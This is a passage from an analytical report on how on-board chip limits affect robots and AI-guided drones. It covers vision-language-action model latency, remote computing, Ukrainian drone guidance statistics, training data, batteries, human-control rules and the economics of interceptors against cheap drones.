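| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 102 | 205 | 273 | 8,000 |
| Power (watts) | 7–25 | 15–60 | 40–130 | about 1,000 |
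| Most passes per second, 7 billion 4-bit parameters | 29 | 59 | 78 | 2,300 |

Thor has about a tenth of the B200's peak speed and two-thirds of its memory, but only one twenty-ninth of its bandwidth. Bandwidth has therefore replaced capacity as the main problem. A Thor could hold a model of 100 billion parameters at 4 bits, but could read the whole model from memory only five times a second.

Part of this gap exists because Thor uses the low-power memory found in phones, while the B200 uses high-bandwidth memory. The B200 delivers nearly four times as much bandwidth per watt as Thor. A robot computer with high-bandwidth memory could narrow the gap without smaller transistors, but it would cost more, and chipmakers already need that memory for data centres.

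### How fast robot models run

Most recent general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces commands for the robot's motors. One part turns the images into tokens, a language model combines them with the instruction, and a final part works out the movements. A VLA usually plans several movements at once, in a group called an action chunk.

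*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best possible speed of π0, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and plans 50 movements at a time by refining random numbers in ten steps. A full plan takes 53 milliseconds on Thor, which allows 19 plans a second, and 3 milliseconds on a B100, a data-centre chip.

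Memory accounts for most of the difference. The part of π0 that refines the movements has 300 million parameters, which take up 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Reading them ten times means moving 6 gigabytes, which takes Thor about 22 of the 26 milliseconds the researchers calculate for this stage.

They consider 10 plans a second acceptable, since cameras usually record 24 to 60 frames a second. They also looked at larger versions of the design. A 9-billion-parameter version would produce only 3.9 plans a second on Thor and a 17-billion-parameter version 2.1, compared with 74 and 40 on the B100. Keeping the last 1,000 observations in memory would slow even the original-size π0 to 1.3 plans a second on Thor.

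These are upper limits. On a desktop graphics card, carefully written software for π0 reached 73 to 83 per cent of the calculated speed. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that unoptimised software does much worse, based on tests of 18 open models on a Thor with every optional speed-up switched off. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Movements per plan | Time per plan before optimisation | Time after optimisation |
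|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 | 30 | 77 ms | – |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 | 16 | 119 ms | 46 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 | 10 | 318 ms | 44 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 | 8 | 6,300 ms | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 | 8 | over 200 ms | – |

OpenVLA-OFT is a faster version of OpenVLA, one of the first open VLAs. Its time is inferred from that of another model, which cannot be faster than X-VLA, the fastest of all. OpenVLA-OFT takes 2.7 times as long as that model, and so at least 2.7 times as long as X-VLA. π0.5, the successor to π0, normally plans 50 movements, but the optimisation test used 10.

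The number of parameters explained only 9 per cent of the variation in speed on Thor. VLA-0 is only slightly larger than GR00T but takes 53 times as long, because it outputs its movements as 208 tokens, each taking about 30 milliseconds. OpenVLA-OFT has twice as many parameters but produces all its movements in a single step.

The test tasks require 20 movements a second. Ten of the 19 set-ups kept up, some only because they plan far ahead. A robot that makes 50 movements before planning again acts on a picture up to 2.5 seconds old. That delay may be acceptable for clearing a table, but it would be too long for catching a ball.

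Better software and shorter numbers made π0.5 run 7.2 times as fast on the same computer. Preparing the whole program in advance, which the published version of π0.5 does by default, contributed a factor of 2.5, specially written code a further 1.8 and 4-bit parameters a further 1.6. The 4-bit version produced slightly different movements, and the researchers did not measure how often it completed its task. So far, the fastest software exists for only two of the 18 models, and only on Nvidia's computer. An AMD computer with almost the same memory bandwidth took 2 to 2.5 times as long as Nvidia's before optimisation and 6 to 8 times as long after it.

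In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs entirely on the robot, but its announcement did not give the number of parameters or the speed. Developers of open models publish more. The model in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) takes 225 milliseconds to produce a plan on a desktop computer. The paper gives a calculated minimum of 108 milliseconds for that computer's 575-watt graphics card and 340 milliseconds for a 130-watt Thor. At full power, the slower Thor would use less energy per plan, about 44 joules compared with 62 for the graphics card.

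### Smaller models

Developers who can't fit a better computer into a robot can make the model smaller. In distillation, they train a large "teacher" model in a data centre, then train a small "student" model to reproduce its answers. The student often learns more this way than from the original data, because the teacher's output also includes probabilities for the alternatives. If a 500-million-parameter student can replace a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the robot has to read only a fourteenth as much data for each pass.

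Robots can benefit from progress in the data centre through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. A better large model can produce a better small model without making it any bigger, so a robot's old computer can run the improved version. However, the small model has less capacity and tends to do worse in rare situations, which can be the ones where a robot most needs help. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates for language models also suggest that new algorithms have helped small models less than large ones.

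A student model can also learn to take fewer steps. Jiang and colleagues' figures suggest that a plan on Thor would take about 32 milliseconds instead of 53 if π0 refined its movements in two steps instead of ten. Xu and colleagues therefore advise designers to reduce the number of steps before the number of parameters.

Some recent models are designed to be small. *TurboVLA* (2026) produces 32 plans a second in less than 1 gigabyte of memory, though on an RTX 4090, a desktop card with almost four times Thor's bandwidth. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for drones, separates urgent steering from less urgent scene description. On an AGX Orin, it chooses a steering action in 51 milliseconds, almost 20 times a second. Describing the scene in two or three sentences takes about 160 milliseconds, so the drone does that less often. Jiang and colleagues considered running parts of π0 at different rates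 too. If the language model ran only five times a second, Thor could update the movements 28 times a second instead of 19.

For narrow tasks, a small model may even work better than a large one. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry found that several small models, each trained for one type of footage, analysed drone video more accurately than a single large model, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

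### Ten years of slower chips

Because the machine's power supply is fixed, progress on board depends mainly on how much computing each watt can support. If energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, as Rahman found for leading AI chips, it rises 29-fold in ten years (1.4¹⁰), and a 20-watt computer could then do what takes 580 watts today. At 10 per cent a year, efficiency rises only 2.6-fold, and the same computer could do what takes 52 watts today. The faster rate would also close much of the remaining gap to the energy floor.

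The 40 per cent trend may not apply to robots, because Epoch AI bases it on chips that developers use to train models or rent from cloud companies. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor*, a reseller's product page, repeats Nvidia's claim that its Thor robot computer is 7.5 times as fast and 3.5 times as energy-efficient as the earlier AGX Orin. The two went on sale about three and a half years apart, so on these figures efficiency improved by just over 40 per cent a year. But the figures compare 4-bit operations on Thor with 8-bit operations on Orin. With 8-bit operations on both, the efficiency gain falls to about 17 per cent a year.

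Memory bandwidth improved far less than arithmetic speed. It rose by a third between the two computers while maximum power more than doubled, so bandwidth per watt fell by nearly 40 per cent. A model whose speed is limited by memory bandwidth gained little from Thor's faster arithmetic.

Slower progress in chips would delay the use of larger models in robots. The 9-billion-parameter version of π0 produces 3.9 plans a second on Thor, but robots need 10. If the speed available at the same power rises by 40 per cent a year, the model could run fast enough in about three years. At 10 per cent a year, it would take about ten years. For the 17-billion-parameter version, the wait would grow from about five years to more than sixteen.

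Those calculations assume 16-bit parameters. With 4-bit parameters, a Thor would read only a quarter as much data, and the 9-billion-parameter version might reach 15 plans a second on existing hardware. For π0.5, specially written code and 4-bit parameters together brought a 2.9-fold gain, equal to about three years of progress at 40 per cent a year or 11 years at 10 per cent. Developers have not optimised most robot models in this way, so for some years they could make up for slow chips with better software, though they can make most of these savings only once.

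### Sending the work to a data centre

A robot with a good connection can avoid these limits by using a more powerful computer elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues calculated how long this takes for π0. The last column of the table gives the distance that a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in that time.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby B100 over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0.2 m |
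| Nearby B100 over 5G | 28 ms | 0.6 m |
| On board, on a Thor | 53 ms | 1.1 m |
| Nearby B100 over 4G | 73 ms | 1.5 m |
| Distant data centre over 4G | 273 ms | 5.5 m |

Remote computing is faster than the best onboard computer when the connection is good and the server is nearby. It also reduces the robot's weight and lets it use a model far too large to carry. The calculation assumes a strong signal and a server handling only one robot, so real delays will often be longer.

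A robot can send new images to the server before it receives the plan based on the last ones. Over 5G this raises the number of plans from 36 a second to 215, but each plan still arrives 28 milliseconds late. Dividing the model between robot and server usually makes matters worse. If the server runs the language model and the robot works out the movements, the server has to send its intermediate results to the robot, which takes about 258 milliseconds over 5G.

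The owner of a warehouse or factory robot controls the network, and nobody is trying to disrupt it. Slow progress in onboard computers would matter little there, as long as the robot can stop safely when the connection fails. A delivery drone or household robot has less reliable network coverage, and its owner may not want camera images to leave the building.

It is hardest to keep a drone connected in war, because jammers drown out the radio signals that link it to its operator and to navigation satellites. CSIS reports that Russian forces use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a few hundred metres and larger ones to cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jamming also disrupts its own drones. Hills and buildings block signals even without jamming, and operators contend with delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 to 60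 metres.

Armed forces still use remote computing where they can tolerate delays. Ukraine's defence ministry analyses reconnaissance video on its own servers, but the software needs so much computing that the ministry reserves later analysis for footage that people find hard to interpret. Steering a weapon through its last seconds of flight leaves no time to wait for a server, which is the main reason for putting AI on board.

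### How little computing is enough

Tracking one object across a video takes far less computing than running a VLA, which has to follow instructions and handle objects it has never seen. For example, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters of 8 bits each takes up 10 megabytes. Running it on 30 frames a second means reading 0.3 gigabytes per second from memory, less than a three-hundredth of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's smallest computer in the table.

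Many military uses of AI involve specific, predictable tasks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes software for such tasks as easier to put on drones because it needs little processing power or memory. Its examples include recognising images, navigating without satellites and guiding a drone to its target.

Ukraine uses the last of these most widely. A pilot flies the drone by remote control and chooses a target on the screen. Software then follows the target and steers the final approach, so the drone no longer needs the radio link where jamming is most likely. CSIS reports that manufacturers train small models so that they can run on small, inexpensive chips. One company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its guidance unit costs $50 to $100 and was already in serial production.

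If chips stopped improving, this kind of guidance would still work, because it already runs on cheap hardware. Manufacturers could keep improving it with better training data and software, and the price could fall further as they made more units. The idea that physical machines will soon stop gaining from AI is therefore much more plausible for a humanoid robot with a large VLA than for a cheap drone.

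### The hit rates from Ukraine

CSIS reports that AI-based autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that reach their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that Ukrainian forces then often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent. If each drone has a 12 per cent chance of hitting, a hit takes about eight drones on average, and at 75 per cent it takes 1.3.

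The figures come from a CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial. Front-line operators gave the low starting point, saying that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time. CSIS does not say who supplied the higher rate or how many flights it covers. Manufacturers have an interest in a high number, and officers who want more of these drones may have one too.

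The size of the improvement also depends on who would otherwise fly the drone. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help, according to the same operators, so AI guidance would multiply their success rate by about 1.4 to 2.7. CSIS writes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, though going from 15 to 75 per cent would be a fivefold increase. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting ordinary soldiers perform like experts. CSIS reports that they can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

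"Success" is also defined loosely, as coming down within what operators call a reasonable radius. That usually means the drone hits the vehicle or trench but not necessarily its weak point, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it. Commanders might also have given the guided drones to better units or sent them against easier targets, which would make the guidance look more effective than it is. A fair test would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch, including drones lost on the way.

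Despite these doubts, the improvement is probably real, because onboard guidance removes two known causes of failure, a broken radio link and an unsteady pilot, and Ukraine has been buying more of it. The exact figures are much less reliable. Later articles that repeat them, such as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, add no independent measurement.

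AI-guided drones were also rare when CSIS collected its evidence. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. There was no official target for 2025, but Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million, to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025).

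By 2026 Ukraine was giving drone software more to do. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes as saying that Ukraine could send hundreds of drones towards an area over 100 miles away and let AI find military targets there. Searching an area is harder than following a target a pilot has already chosen, so better chips would probably help more with searching. Even so, The Fourth Law told CSIS that its recognition software ran on very inexpensive hardware, although the company was still testing the software.

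Experts interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expect operators to stay involved for years. One warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. A faster chip alone would not solve this reliability problem.

Many of the robots on the battlefield use little AI. The Decoder reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In an attack without infantry in December 2024, soldiers drove the robots by remote control. Remote-controlled robots need hardly any on-board computing, as long as the radio link holds.

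## What holds back robots and autonomous weapons besides chips

A faster chip improves a robot only if slow computing was holding it back. Robots also need training data, hands with touch sensors, batteries, working cameras and factories to build them, and governments may not let armed robots act without human control. Where one of these limits robots more than computing does, a stall in chip progress would make little difference for now.

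### Training data from real bodies

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written, but robot developers have no comparable supply of recorded movements, so they make their own. A person steers a robot through a task, or does the task with a hand-held gripper, while cameras and sensors record what happens. The robot's model then learns to imitate these recordings, called demonstrations.

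In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers measured how a robot arm's performance grows with such data. They recorded two tasks, pouring water from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its mat, in 32 places with a different bottle or mouse in each. They then trained models on different shares of the data and scored them from 0 to 1 in eight new places with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

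1 − score = β × N^(−α)

N is the number of places, and β and α are constants that depend on the task. For the mouse task, the score was about 0.93 with 32 places, and the researchers predicted that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. Cutting the shortfall from a perfect score to about a seventh would thus take 37 times as many places. This puts α at about 0.5, which means that halving the shortfall takes about four times as many places. Repeating the task in the same place helped little after about 50 demonstrations.

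The researchers then tried two more tasks, for which four people collected data in one afternoon. In unfamiliar places, the robot folded a towel in 87.5 per cent of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90 per cent. But each model could do only one task, and the researchers did not examine how much data a robot needs before it can handle new tasks.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that lets robots perform many tasks. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, gathered over 100,000 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers, or more than 50 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. To measure the effect of more data and larger models, it trained models on up to 20,000 of those hours and tested robots on four tidying tasks in unfamiliar places. A model with 5.1 billion parameters succeeded 26 per cent of the time without the recordings, 53 per cent with 2,500 hours, 69 per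 cent with 10,000 and 75 per cent with 20,000. With all 20,000 hours, a model with 2.6 billion parameters succeeded 61 per cent of the time and one with 10.5 billion succeeded 79 per cent of the time.

Xiaomi considers data the main bottleneck, because the model's prediction errors depended more on the amount of data than on the number of parameters. The success rates are less clear. From 2,500 hours upwards, doubling the data added about 7 percentage points on average, while doubling the model size added about 9, but the last doublings added 6 and 4 points respectively. Since a larger model needs more computing on the robot, data and computing both seem to be limits.

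Nobody knows how far these gains will continue. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports improvement with more data, using about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of robot, but *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls scaling laws in robotics largely an open question because good data is scarce. For weapons, the scarcest data comes from combat. Ferguson argues that Ukraine has the best combat data and that China, which has fought no war since 1979, has far too little.

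### Touch and dexterity

General-purpose AI models can now control robots without training on robot data, so researchers can test a model's understanding of a task separately from its skill at carrying it out. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team from the robot company Galbot tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated robots. On ten tasks, mostly picking up an object and placing it somewhere, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, while the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 18.

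The order was reversed on ten tasks for robot hands with fingers, where Astra scored 16.6 out of 100 and π0.5 scored 44.2 after training on 1,000 demonstrations of those tasks. Astra sometimes failed to grasp the object because the fingers closed together and pushed it away. The best score, 61.6, came from letting π0.5 propose the movements and Astra correct them, although Astra changed only 12 per cent of the steps.

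A simulated walking test shows that computing speed was not the only problem. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, so the robot moved as if Astra had answered instantly, yet none of five attempts reached the goal.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* that Astra could use touch readings to correct its movements and could reliably pick up and place objects. However, its overall success rate on real robots was only 40 per cent. Unsafe grips, movements the arm could not make and poor alignment caused the failures. In simulated tasks requiring exact positioning and turning, it succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

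Handling objects also requires quick reactions, which are harder to achieve with a large model. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a small network that ran on a desktop graphics card and took 5 milliseconds to choose a movement. When the researchers slowed this to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jerky and performed much worse. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping fast control on the robot, since sending every force reading to a remote language model adds delay without improving the decision.

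### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates compound when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.5 per cent of the time. If the robot could instead notice every failure and retry that step once, with a 95 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it would complete the task 95 per cent of the time.

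In a simulated kitchen, Xiaomi's model completed 80 per cent of tasks that used a single skill, 57 per cent of longer tasks it had trained on and 32 per cent of longer tasks that were new to it. *RoboLab* (2026), another set of simulated tests, found that every model it covered succeeded less often as tasks got longer. The robots often did part of the job and failed near the end.

Real robots do better on short tasks. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 82 per cent on six tasks, against 66 per cent for π0.5, after the researchers changed the lighting, background and object positions. Like Xiaomi's figures, these come from the model's developers. A household robot with this success rate would fail almost one chore in five, so somebody would have to watch it.

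General-purpose robots still struggle in ordinary surroundings, and most published tests of them are small and narrow, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). A robot that succeeds in 9 out of 10 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 55 to almost 100 per cent.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that wider training data does not by itself prepare robots for real use, where failures are expensive, hard to diagnose and often irreversible. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) similarly concludes that although Astra comes close to the maximum score on many separate benchmarks when it has enough time and good supporting software, long tasks, recovery from failure, cost and safety remain difficult.

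### Batteries

Lithium-ion cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram when Sony began selling them in 1991, and good commercial cells now store roughly 250 to 300. That is an improvement of 3 to 4 per cent a year, while the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 per cent a year. Whether a robot gains more from better chips or better batteries depends on how much of its energy goes into computing.

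*Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) studied the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. Its motors and sensors draw about 30 watts, and its battery holds 216 watt-hours. If a remote server does the computing and the robot carries only a 6-watt board to send data, the battery lasts six hours. The researchers estimate that this is up to 160 per cent longer than with a large on-board computer such as Nvidia's Thor. In the worst case, then, the battery lasts 2.3 hours with an on-board computer, which uses about two-thirds of the energy.

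For this robot to run for six hours with the computer on board, either chips would have to become about 11 times as efficient, or a battery of the same weight would have to store 2.6 times as much energy. The first would take seven years if chips improved by 40 per cent a year, and the second about 24 years if batteries improved by 4 per cent a year.

A 200-watt drone with a 20-watt computer, by contrast, would fly only about a quarter longer if it carried no computer at all. Any further gain in flight time has to come from the battery, the motors or a lighter frame.

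### Bad weather and decoys

More computing can help a machine interpret an image, but it can't restore detail that the camera never captured. Pohland and colleagues tested mapping software that identified 59 objects in a room from video of 640 by 480 pixels at 15 frames a second. It found 81 per cent of them at 160 by 120 pixels, and 71 per cent at one full-size frame a second. The researchers reduced the video to save network capacity, but fog, rain and darkness also remove detail. Radar or a heat camera can work in some of these conditions, but either adds weight.

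Decoys are harder to deal with because even a clear image may not expose them. From above, an inflatable tank can look just like a real one. A larger model might notice that the tank has left no tracks, but the enemy can fake those too. The drone may then need a heat camera or a closer look to tell the difference.

### Factory output

In war, the number of drones can matter more than how intelligent they are. Ferguson writes that Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026, while the US Defense Department planned in December 2025 to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, though many of these are probably civilian.

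If one country launched ten million simple drones, each with a 12 per cent chance of hitting its target, they would score 1.2 million hits. Front-line operators gave CSIS roughly that hit rate for unguided drones. A rival with only 300,000 drones could score at most 300,000 hits, however good their on-board computing. The rival would need more factories, motors and batteries before it needed better chips.

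### Rules on human control

Some limits are deliberate. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, but a government could adopt a stricter rule. An operator who had to approve each target, and took 30 seconds each time, could approve at most 120 an hour, however fast the drones' computers were.

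Such a rule would matter most where jamming cuts the radio link, because a drone that cannot receive approval would have to turn back. It would hardly affect Ukraine's most common kind of guidance, because a pilot has already chosen the target.

Some people have proposed a treaty banning lethal AI drones. Ferguson thinks it would fail because governments can easily hide software and training data from inspectors. If he is right, rules will hold back only the countries that choose to follow them, and even those countries may relax the rules during a war.

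### The same machine with ten times the computing

To test whether computing is the limit for a particular task, a developer can ask whether the same machine would succeed more often with ten times the computing and no extra weight, heat or power use. The body, sensors, battery and training data stay the same, but the extra computing could run the same model faster or run a larger one. Remote computers make the test practical because they add computing without changing the robot.

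No experiment matches the test exactly, but several come close. The first three results in the table are from Pohland and colleagues, with 20 attempts on each computer, and the last is from Xiaomi.

| Task | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed arms hand over a roll of tape and box it | AGX Orin to Thor, 3 times as fast | 30% | 80% |
| The same | Thor to A100 server, 2.4 times as fast | 80% | 80% |
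| Wheeled robot avoids an obstacle hidden by a corner | Orin Nano to AGX Orin | 70% | 100% |
| Tidying in unfamiliar places | 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters | 61% | 79% |

A warehouse arm does much the same job as the two arms with the tape. On the AGX Orin, π0.5 took 440 milliseconds to produce each plan, so the arms ran out of planned movements and kept stopping. On Thor it took 144 milliseconds, which was fast enough, and cutting this to 60 milliseconds on the server brought no further benefit. Ten times the computing would therefore help an arm only if its plans were arriving late.

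Most warehouses can reach that point without better on-board chips. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a nearby server produced plans up to three times as fast as a Thor on the robot, even including wireless network time. But in Pohland and colleagues' test with a modest workstation, network delays reduced the success rate from 80 to 70 per cent. A faster server restored it, though the difference is only two attempts in 20. Developers can also adjust how many movements the robot makes before it switches to a new plan. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the best number was two with a slow on-board computer and five with a distant data centre.

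A household robot is more likely to benefit from better chips. Pohland and colleagues found that the software for mapping, planning, moving and handling objects together needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than the 32 gigabytes on their AGX Orin. They also tried DreamZero, a model that predicts video of what will happen next and chooses movements to match. It takes 19 seconds to produce a plan on Thor but needs to take less than one, so even a tenfold speedup would not be enough. Xiaomi's results suggest that a larger model would help with tidying about as much as more data would.

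A home server could supply some of this computing. The navigation robot in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) responded in 196 milliseconds on average with a remote server and 204 with an on-board Thor computer. The remote server's response times varied more, so the on-board computer was better for following a moving person or object.

How much a surveillance drone would gain from extra computing depends on what it has to do alone. If it flies a planned route and sends video to people, it would gain little, because the battery limits how far it can fly and the camera limits what it can see. A drone that flies among buildings needs to react quickly. The nearest comparison in the table is the wheeled robot. On the smallest computer, it sometimes took up to half a second to update its map, and it hit the obstacle. A drone could avoid this by flying more slowly, but that would reduce its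 range.

A drone that has to search for something and decide what to report could gain more. Astra found the object in 82 per cent of simulated indoor searches, the best result among the systems the Galbot team compared. But it took long detours, which would drain a drone's battery.

### Whether larger models could replace robot data

The test keeps the training data fixed, but a larger model might need less data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose model with 552 billion parameters to a much smaller network that computes a robot's movements. They trained only the smaller network on robot data and compared the result with versions built on models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

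In one set of simulated tasks, the largest version succeeded 88 per cent of the time after ten demonstrations of each task. The 2-billion version needed 50 demonstrations to reach 86 per cent. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings, the largest version succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the others at most 31 per cent. A real robot's success at plugging in a charger rose from 4 attempts in 10 to 9, and all the failures occurred during insertion. If these gains hold up, more computing could ease the data shortage and improve dexterity, and computing would be the main limit after all.

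There are reasons to be cautious about the advantage of size. With 50 demonstrations of each task, the 32-billion-parameter version did as well as the largest one on the first set of tasks, so the advantage may disappear once a developer has enough data. In a simulated kitchen, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters brought no clear gain, and only the 552-billion version did better. That version came from a different developer, DeepSeek, whose training methods may matter as much as the model's size. If the two robots in the charger test were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 6 per cent of the time. A version based on π0.5, a far smaller model trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded 8 times out of 10.

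Even if size is the reason, few robots could carry the computer needed to run such a model. Yu and colleagues ran theirs on four Nvidia H200 chips, which can draw about 2,800 watts in total, over 20 times as much as Thor. A factory arm could already use such a model from a nearby server. For a robot that has to work without a connection, closing the gap would take about nine years if chip efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, or about 32 years at 10 per cent. It could take less time if developers got the same results from a smaller model.

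## When it makes sense to pay more than the attacker

Critics of the last step, the claim that a rich nation can stay ahead by spending more, usually cite the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of stopping one weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. The ratio leaves out the damage the weapon would have done, so it can't determine whether a particular shot is worth firing. It only helps to estimate how long the defender can afford to keep firing.

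### One shot and a long campaign

A single shot is worth firing if

price of interceptor < chance of success × damage if the weapon gets through

Suppose a $35,000 drone is flying towards a $50 million target, and the defender has a $1 million interceptor that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the drone is certain to destroy the target unless it is stopped, firing the interceptor prevents $40 million of damage on average, 40 times the interceptor's price. The drone's price doesn't affect this calculation, so the shot would be just as worthwhile against a $500 drone that could do the same damage.

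The defender may want to fire several interceptors at once. A second interceptor helps only if the first misses, so it prevents an average of $8 million of damage. On average, a third prevents $1.6 million and a fourth only $320,000, which is less than it costs.

Over a long campaign the price of the drone does matter, because it determines how many the attacker can send. The defender can keep up only if

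defender's budget ÷ attacker's budget ≥ interceptors per drone × price of interceptor ÷ price of drone

A defender who fires one interceptor at each drone must outspend the attacker about 29 to 1. An attacker with $100 million can buy about 2,860 drones, and the defender needs $2.9 billion to fire once at each. About 570 drones still get through. Firing three interceptors at each drone would stop more than 99 per cent of the drones, but would raise the spending ratio to 86 to 1.

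Whether a country can afford this depends on its opponent. Ekman (2015) writes in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* that the United States could bear such a disadvantage indefinitely against countries with small economies. The $2.9 billion would have been less than half a per cent of the 2012 US defence budget of $646 billion. China spent about $180 billion on defence that year. If it had spent 1 per cent of that on such drones, the United States would have needed $51 billion for interceptors. Ekman cites an estimate that the United States spent $226 billion on forces that could fight in the Far East, and the interceptors would have taken nearly a quarter of that.

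People who defend the use of expensive interceptors usually consider one shot at a time. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by a US Army air defence officer, argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) makes the same point using the example of Tower 22, a base in Jordan where one drone killed three American soldiers in 2024. These are good reasons to fire an interceptor, but they do not show that the defender can keep firing them for years.

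CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* defends the American decision to shoot down missiles and drones that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, fired at ships in the Red Sea. It concedes that the United States cannot afford to do this for ever, but argues that air defence gives it time to end the threat by other means. Even a defender who cannot afford a long campaign loses money by holding fire, since each drone that gets through does more damage than the interceptor would have cost.

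Choosing a cheaper weapon can also be a mistake. In one engagement that CSIS describes, an American destroyer used its gun to stop a cruise missile. The shells probably cost less than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of a ship worth about $2 billion. Raising the chance of saving such a ship by one percentage point is worth about $20 million.

### Stocks, decoys and slow production

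Ships carry only the missiles they loaded in port, so the real cost of firing an interceptor is not having it for a later attack. Suppose that firing at the drone makes it 5 percentage points more likely that a $2 billion ship will have no interceptors left when a missile that would sink it arrives. The expected loss is $80 million (0.05 × 0.8 × $2 billion), twice the damage that the shot prevents, so the ship should save the interceptor. Israel made a similar choice in October 2024, when Iran launched 200 ballistic missiles at it in one night. According to the Modern War Institute, Israel let through some missiles that it considered less destructive.

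Decoys affect the economics of a long campaign much more than the decision to fire a single shot. If the attacker sends four $5,000 decoys with each drone and the defender cannot tell them apart, only one shot in five is aimed at a real drone. Each shot then prevents $8 million of damage on average, which still justifies its price. The attacker would need about 40 decoys per drone before a shot was no longer worth firing. But even with four decoys, the defender spends $5 million on a group that cost the attacker $55,000, a ratio of 91 to 1.

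Slow production can make the size of the budget almost irrelevant. Suppose the defender has 1,000 interceptors and makes 50 a month, while the attacker launches 300 drones a month. If the defender fires one interceptor at each drone, the stock runs out after four months. The defender then has one interceptor for every six drones, and more money helps only after it has paid for new factories. A country much richer than its attacker could still lose, unless it used the four months to increase production or find another defence.

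### The missile-defence debates

American officials argued about the same problem in the 1960s, when the attacking weapons were nuclear missiles. In 1959 the US Army had proposed Nike-Zeus, a system of 120 batteries with 50 interceptors each, spread over 35 centres, for $13–14 billion. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, reviewed its weaknesses. The plan was to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile. An average centre would have had about 170 interceptors, so some 57 missiles would have exhausted it.

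The attacker could also choose where to strike, while the defender had to place short-range interceptors in advance. If the Soviet Union had built one more missile, it could have aimed it at any of the 35 centres. To keep them all equally safe, the United States would have needed three more interceptors at each, or 105 in total. The cost-exchange ratio for a single engagement leaves out the extra interceptors at the other 34 centres.

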